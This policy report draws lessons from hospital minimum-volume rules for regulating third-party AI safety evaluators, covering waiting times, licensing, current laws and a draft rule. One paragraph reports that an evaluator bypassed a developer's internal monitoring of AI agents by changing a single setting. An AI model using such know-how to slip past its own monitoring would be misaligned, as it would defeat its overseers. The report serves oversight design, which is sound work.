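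Longer journeys don't seem to harm the people who make them. *What is the impact of longer patient travel distances and times* found no link between distance and death within 90 days among 6,880 people in England who had an artificial knee replaced. *Timeliness of Colorectal Cancer Care in Veterans* found no such link over two years among American veterans with bowel cancer. But studies of people who had an operation leave out those who decided against it because the hospital was too far away.

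This objection barely applies to AI testing, because evaluators can test most models remotely, and an embedded team's travel costs are trivial compared with the cost of training a model. But access could still be unequal if only a few evaluators qualify. The largest developers could reserve most of the evaluators' time under long contracts, and a small company with one risky model might be unable to find a tester. Infection Control Today reported a similar complaint about hospitals, that concentrating operations could make well-equipped hospitals richer and leave the others with even less.

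#### Lost skill where the work stops

A hospital that stops doing an operation also loses the people who know how to handle its complications. Morris and colleagues cite research which found that results got worse after London's reorganization for stroke patients who were not treated at the specialist units. The other hospitals may have lost skill, or their remaining stroke patients may have been harder to treat, since some were probably already in the hospital for another illness when they had their stroke.

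Concentrating AI evaluation in a few specialists would leave other organizations out of practice. This would matter when a specialist closed or had to step aside and another organization had to replace it. AI evaluation has no equivalent of an emergency patient who arrives at the wrong hospital. But as with German hospital departments, a regulator could break up the other organizations' evaluation teams much faster than it could rebuild them.

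#### Good small providers

A volume minimum treats every provider below it as unsafe, including those with excellent results. Supporters reply, as Dimick did, that small hospitals do too few rare operations for anyone to tell which hospitals are good.

The reply is weaker for AI evaluators, because their volume can change sharply for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, METR would have met a minimum of five model evaluation reports a year in 2025 but not in 2026, when it turned to other kinds of assessment.

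#### Cases taken to reach a quota

The German knee figures suggest that some hospitals did extra operations to stay above the minimum. An AI evaluator could likewise keep its volume up by running quick tests of unimportant models. Those tests would take up time that skilled people could have spent on a more dangerous model, and they would make the evaluator's official volume a less accurate measure of its experience.

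A minimum caseload would also give developers more power over evaluators. If an evaluator needed ten cases a year to keep its license and had only nine, its whole business would depend on the tenth client, who could demand a gentler report. Hospitals rarely face this pressure because a single patient has little to gain from a surgeon's need to reach a quota.

#### No route for newcomers

Unless a minimum-volume rule makes an exception for new providers, it shuts them out, because they can't reach the minimum without first doing the work. In Germany, 61 hospitals began offering knee replacements while the rule was suspended, which suggests that it had been keeping hospitals out. All of them stayed below 50 operations a year, so supporters of the rule would say that it had rightly kept them out.

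Minimum-volume rules can keep out newcomers, which is a bigger problem for AI testing than for surgery. A young surgeon can train at a busy hospital, and a country with enough centers for pancreatic surgery doesn't need a new one. AI evaluators are few and their methods are still changing, so a new organization may be the only one with a method that finds a fault the others miss.

#### Longer waits

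Concentration can also overload the remaining providers. In SNS's account of the Swedish clinic closures, the economist Daniel Avdic warned that too much concentration could give staff at the remaining clinics an untenable workload and make other groups of patients worse off. Overloaded AI testers would delay a developer's release or, as with Europe's medical devices, lead to pressure on the regulator to waive the test.

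How long developers wait depends mostly on how busy the evaluators are. If requests arrive at random and evaluations vary in length, a standard result from queueing theory for a single team is

average wait = average length of an evaluation × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the time that the team is busy. If an evaluation takes four weeks on average, the wait is four weeks for a team that is busy half the time, 16 weeks at 80% and 36 weeks at 90%.

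If three equally skilled teams, each busy 80% of the time, shared one queue and every developer took the first team available, the average wait would fall from 16 weeks to a little over four. One large evaluator could arrange this internally, but so could three separate evaluators if developers were willing to use any of them. Long waits are therefore more a reason to add spare capacity and use common contracts than to choose a particular number of organizations. Real developers would probably wait longer than the formula predicts, because they often want their tests at the same time, before competing releases.

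#### Judging results directly

The last objection is that a regulator should measure quality directly instead of using volume as a substitute. AOK-Bundesverband's *Malzahn* (2026), an interview with the insurer group's hospital expert Jürgen Malzahn, cites a report estimating that excluding hospitals with below-average results from certain procedures would save several million euros a year. Judging hospitals by their results could work for common operations such as knee replacement, but not for rare ones.

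AI evaluators also handle too few cases, but a regulator could test them with planted faults, as in the trial described earlier. A health authority can't create patients with known tumors to see which hospitals cure them. Evaluators might do better on planted faults than on real ones, but the test would still directly measure their skill at the kind of difficult, rare work for which health authorities have to judge hospitals by volume.

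## Write a rule for AI evaluators

Most laws and agreements that call for outside scrutiny of frontier AI describe a suitable evaluator in a sentence or two. A regulator who wants to set the number of evaluators and how much practice each one needs will have to write that part of the rule almost from scratch.

### What current rules require

Illinois has gone furthest. From January 1, 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and followed its own published safety framework, and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to test any models.

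The version of the bill that passed its first chamber requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence," which includes having hired or contracted with technical experts in frontier model safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes the enacted version in similar terms. The bill sets no minimum number of audits and requires no license. A firm can have experience in hiring experts without having experience in finding faults, so an accounting firm that had recruited a few AI safety researchers could probably qualify before auditing any developer.

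The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, and a lead auditor must sign it. Illinois will therefore have some of the records it would need to count experience by person as well as by firm.

California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date gave the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the Illinois law depends on. If a regulator began the two-year planted-fault trial described earlier in this report in January 2027, the results would not be ready in time.

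The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test their models, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the qualifications as relevant academic or professional technical expertise and strict security and confidentiality protocols.

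The Code exempts a company from using an outside evaluator if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. If a strict licensing rule concentrated the work in so few qualified evaluators that all were fully booked, more companies could use the second exemption to release models without an outside test.

Three bills before the US Congress would go further, and they differ on who should do the testing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations instead. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American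 AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes an earlier draft that would have required third-party audits and let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards.

Voluntary commitments are moving faster than any of these laws. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement is nonbinding, as *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes. Its standards on controlling AI are due in January, after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. With so little time, the companies will probably hire organizations they already know.

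### Licenses, accreditation and lead auditors

The simplest way to concentrate testing is to license a few evaluators and bar everyone else. The regulator can then inspect each evaluator's security closely, and each gets regular work. But the regulator would have to choose them without knowing which evaluators find the most faults, and would find it hard to revoke a license if the others had no spare capacity. Licensing makes most sense when evaluators need something that could do great harm in the wrong hands, such as a copy of a model's weights.

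Open registration is the other extreme. Under a bill in the California Legislature's 2025–2026 session, AI auditors would enroll with the state by describing their services in no more than 200 words, explaining their procedures, and giving any qualifications they chose to list. Registration would identify the auditors without showing the state which ones were competent.

Accreditation lets anyone apply but admits only those who pass a check. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certification, with endorsements for specialties, which could suit a small biology group. They also want an "auditor of auditors," a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

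Such a body would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the evaluators it oversees. If established evaluators dominated it, they could write standards around their own methods and keep out rivals who work differently. The entrance test also matters, because an applicant can have the required degrees, written policies and insurance but be unable to find a fault. Testing applicants on planted faults measures that skill directly and lets in talented newcomers with no track record.

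A lead auditor with specialist subcontractors would fit the Illinois wording well, which lets an auditor gain experience by "contracting with" experts. But the lead auditor would hire the specialists, and a consultancy that wants to keep a developer's business could stop hiring the small group that keeps finding problems. As a safeguard, each subcontractor could sign its own findings and attach them, unedited, to the report that goes to the regulator. A volume rule would also have to credit the specialists for this work. Otherwise a lead auditor could accumulate ten cases a year while others did all the testing.

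### What the government should test itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for dividing the work between government and private evaluators. It compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, for high-risk industries including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Governments did more of the auditing themselves when the potential harm to outsiders was high, the risk was uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a company's claims were costly to check. They were also more involved in industries with only a few companies.

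Aviation scores high on these factors, and public bodies there help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Stein and colleagues then asked who has, or could develop, the staff, expertise and access to do each kind of AI audit. They concluded that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private evaluators under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security.

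The comparison shows how governments have divided such work, but not whether the division made anyone safer, because Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective the nine systems were. Developers have also departed from the plan since 2024. The evaluator whose access at Anthropic is closest to an employee's is METR, a private nonprofit. The SAFE AI Act would bring the United States closer to the original proposal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Celeste Maloy, one of the act's sponsors, as saying that it "brings in an outside set of eyes."

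The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a proposed new market of private assessors. But it also warns that a requirement to test models before release is effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body in the US or EU might need hundreds of employees for auditing.

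A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees, but an election or a budget cut can quickly change its priorities. Private evaluators who keep working on the same risks would give a country a backup. They could also check the government's tests for blind spots.

### Several evaluators inside one company

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. They ask developers to embed several evaluation organizations "across a range of priority risk areas," each with deep expertise, and to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from company staff's. Several signatories work for evaluators that would get more business if developers agreed, though others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are university professors.

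A developer could meet this condition by giving each organization a separate assignment, as OpenAI did with its four assessors. To ensure a second search for the same faults, the rule has to require two evaluators to examine the same question with different methods.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), offer the most detailed design for this kind of work. They recommend that embedded evaluators:

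- stay continuously, because the company's models and controls change too quickly for occasional visits;
- have the same access as the employees who do comparable risk assessments;
- publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and state whether any redactions affect the conclusions;
- take findings to a named senior employee, and serious or unresolved ones to the board.

They would eventually add a way to take the most serious concerns to the government. They also want evaluators to involve more than one organization "where necessary."

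In an early assessment in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. Changing a single software setting was enough to make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. METR said that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This favors evaluators who return to the same company or stay there.

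In the second assessment, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face incident. Their visit was planned for two days but lasted six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and the AI tools for the analysis cost about $400,000. A small evaluator could not afford many investigations on that scale unless somebody else paid for the computing.

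Continuous assessment would also need many more people. METR has six at Anthropic. Teams of that size at eight developers would total 48 people, or 96 if two organizations evaluated each developer. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary measure where evaluators don't yet have the capacity.

### How many evaluators a minimum volume allows

A minimum volume limits the number of evaluators even if the regulator never sets a limit directly. If each evaluator must do at least *m* evaluations a year, the most that can qualify is

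evaluations a year / *m*, rounded down.

Suppose eight developers each release four major models a year. That makes 32 evaluations a year if one evaluator tests each model, and 64 if two do. The table shows how many evaluators can meet a minimum of ten evaluations a year under these and other invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Evaluations a year | Most evaluators that can qualify |
|---|---|---|
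| One evaluator for each model | 32 | 3 |
| Two evaluators for each model | 64 | 6 |
| A second evaluator only for the eight riskiest models | 40 | 4 |
| The government tests the eight riskiest models, and one private evaluator tests each of the others | 24 private | 2 private |
| Two releases per developer, with one evaluator each | 16 | 1 |
| Half of the 32 models need a biology test, and the minimum counts only those | 16 | 1 |
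| One audit of each company a year, as in Illinois | 8 | 0 |

The same minimum can thus allow six evaluators, only one, or none. A rule that counts each specialty separately is the most likely to leave one or none, because it divides an already small number of cases. But skill in one specialty may not carry over well to another, so a rule that counts them together may not measure useful practice.

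The last column gives the most evaluators that could qualify, which assumes they share the work almost evenly. With 32 evaluations, three evaluators can all reach ten only if none of them does more than 12. Three fewer releases in a year would leave 29 evaluations, too few for all three to reach ten. Either way, an evaluator could lose its right to work that year without having become any worse.

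Assigning evaluators at random helps keep them honest but makes this problem worse. If the regulator drew one of the three evaluators at random for each of the 32 models, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one evaluator tested fewer than ten. The regulator could avoid this by first setting how many models each evaluator tests and then drawing which ones.

A newcomer could reach ten only by pushing one of the other three below it, since four evaluators would need 40 cases between them.

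Embedded work doesn't fit the count either. A team that spends a year inside one developer and publishes four quarterly reports could count as having done one case or four. If it counts as one, no evaluator could reach the minimum of ten with only eight developers. If it counts as four, an evaluator would need teams inside three developers at once to reach ten, which would give one organization access to more companies' secrets.

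A better rule starts from the number of evaluators the country needs. Two may have to test the riskiest models, a third may have to replace one that has a conflict of interest, and others provide spare capacity. If the regulator wants five evaluators and there are 32 evaluations a year, the minimum for each evaluator can be no higher than six. With 64 evaluations, it can be no higher than 12. For the 16 biology tests, it can be no higher than three, which may be too little practice to make a difference.

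The regulator could get around this limit by preparing four practice models a year with planted faults and having every evaluator test all of them. Five evaluators sharing 32 real evaluations would do about six each, and the practice models would bring each to about ten without taking cases from the others. Because all the evaluators would test the same practice models, their results would be easy to compare. Unlike real evaluations, the practice models would also come with answers, so evaluators would learn what they had missed.

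### A first draft

A rule that follows from these points might have seven provisions:

1. Any organization may run standardized benchmarks if it publishes its settings and full results.
2. An evaluator needs accreditation in a specialty to test dangerous abilities or look for deception. It earns this by passing a planted-fault test, which it repeats every year, and by showing that it can protect confidential material.
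3. There is no fixed minimum of real cases at first. The person leading an evaluation must have worked on at least three in the past two years, of which up to two may be practice models.
4. A newcomer that passes the test may lead its first real evaluation with an experienced evaluator reviewing the plan and the doubtful results.
5. For the riskiest models, two accredited evaluators examine the same dangers with different methods, and each submits its findings before seeing the other's.
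6. Government evaluators lead tests that need classified information or detailed knowledge of weapons. A cleared outside team checks a sample of their work.
7. If fewer than three evaluators hold accreditation in a specialty, the regulator pays to train more. It does not lower the pass mark or waive the test.

The numbers in the third provision are guesses, and a regulator should treat them that way. To avoid relying on developers' own tests to pick out the riskiest models, the regulator could include any model clearly more capable than its predecessors, plus a few others chosen at random.

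Planted-fault tests are also unproven. Evaluators may learn what the regulator's faults look like, and rewarding them for finding those faults may draw effort away from dangers nobody has thought to plant. The regulator should therefore change the faults every year, invite outsiders to design some of them, and compare the results with faults found in real use. A bad test would still be easier to notice than a bad minimum volume, because the test produces results that people can examine.

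### Signs that the rule is failing

The regulator should start collecting data before the rule takes effect, so that it has something to compare later results with.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Planted faults found | Accredited evaluators find no more than applicants who failed to get accreditation in earlier years |
| Audits and evaluations repeated by a second team | The second team finds serious faults that the first one missed |
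| Agreement between evaluators | They find few of the same faults, or use such similar methods that agreement means little |
| Waiting times | Developers wait longer, or more models go out untested |
| Each client's share of an evaluator's revenue | One developer provides so much that the evaluator could not afford to lose it |
| New entrants | Newcomers pass the test but get no work |

Any one evaluator's results on the planted faults will be noisy. With four faults in each of the four practice models, an evaluator has 16 chances a year to find one, so finding 12 is not clearly better than finding 9. Five evaluators together have 80 chances, which is enough to notice a large change across the field. But all five face the same 16 faults, so an unusually hard set would lower everyone's scores. Repeating a few kinds of fault each year would help show whether scores fell because the test got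 harder or because the evaluators got worse. Letting unaccredited organizations take the test would show whether the rule is keeping out people who could do the work.

Repeating a fifth of 32 evaluations would mean about six repeats a year. Even if the second team found nothing new in those six, the first team might still be missing faults that the second could find in as many as 39% of evaluations, by the same calculation as for a tester with a perfect record. The regulator would need to combine several years of results before drawing conclusions. It can learn from a single missed fault sooner if the second team works out why the first missed it.

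A high rate of agreement between evaluators can be misleading because most possible faults are absent. Suppose two evaluators check a model for the same 100 possible faults. Each reports six real ones, and two of these appear in both reports. They agree on 92 of the 100 items, but each has missed four faults that the other found. The regulator should therefore look at how much their lists of confirmed faults overlap.

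Waiting times can rise well before evaluators run out of capacity. If three evaluators could each do 12 evaluations a year and had 32 between them, they would be busy 89% of the time. With separate queues, the waiting-time formula from the previous section gives an average wait eight times as long as an evaluation. The regulator should also count how often companies use an exception like the EU Code's for companies that can't find an evaluator. Companies that use the exception leave the queue, so waiting times could fall even as oversight got worse.

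A cap on how much of an evaluator's revenue can come from one developer can conflict with a minimum number of evaluations. Suppose an evaluator earns all its revenue from ten equally priced evaluations, and the cap is 15%. Two evaluations for the same developer would bring in 20%, so the evaluator can do only one for each, and eight developers would provide only eight of the ten. A central fund that pays evaluators would avoid this conflict, but the regulator should still record whose models each evaluator tests, because evaluators would still depend on developers for access to the models.

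The regulator should record how many new organizations apply, pass, lead a first evaluation and are still working two years later. If few apply, security or the test itself may cost too much. If many pass but few get work, developers are probably staying with the evaluators they know, and the regulator could reserve some assignments for newcomers. If newcomers get work but soon close, irregular income may be the cause, and a funder could help more by guaranteeing them several evaluations a year than by paying for another round of training.
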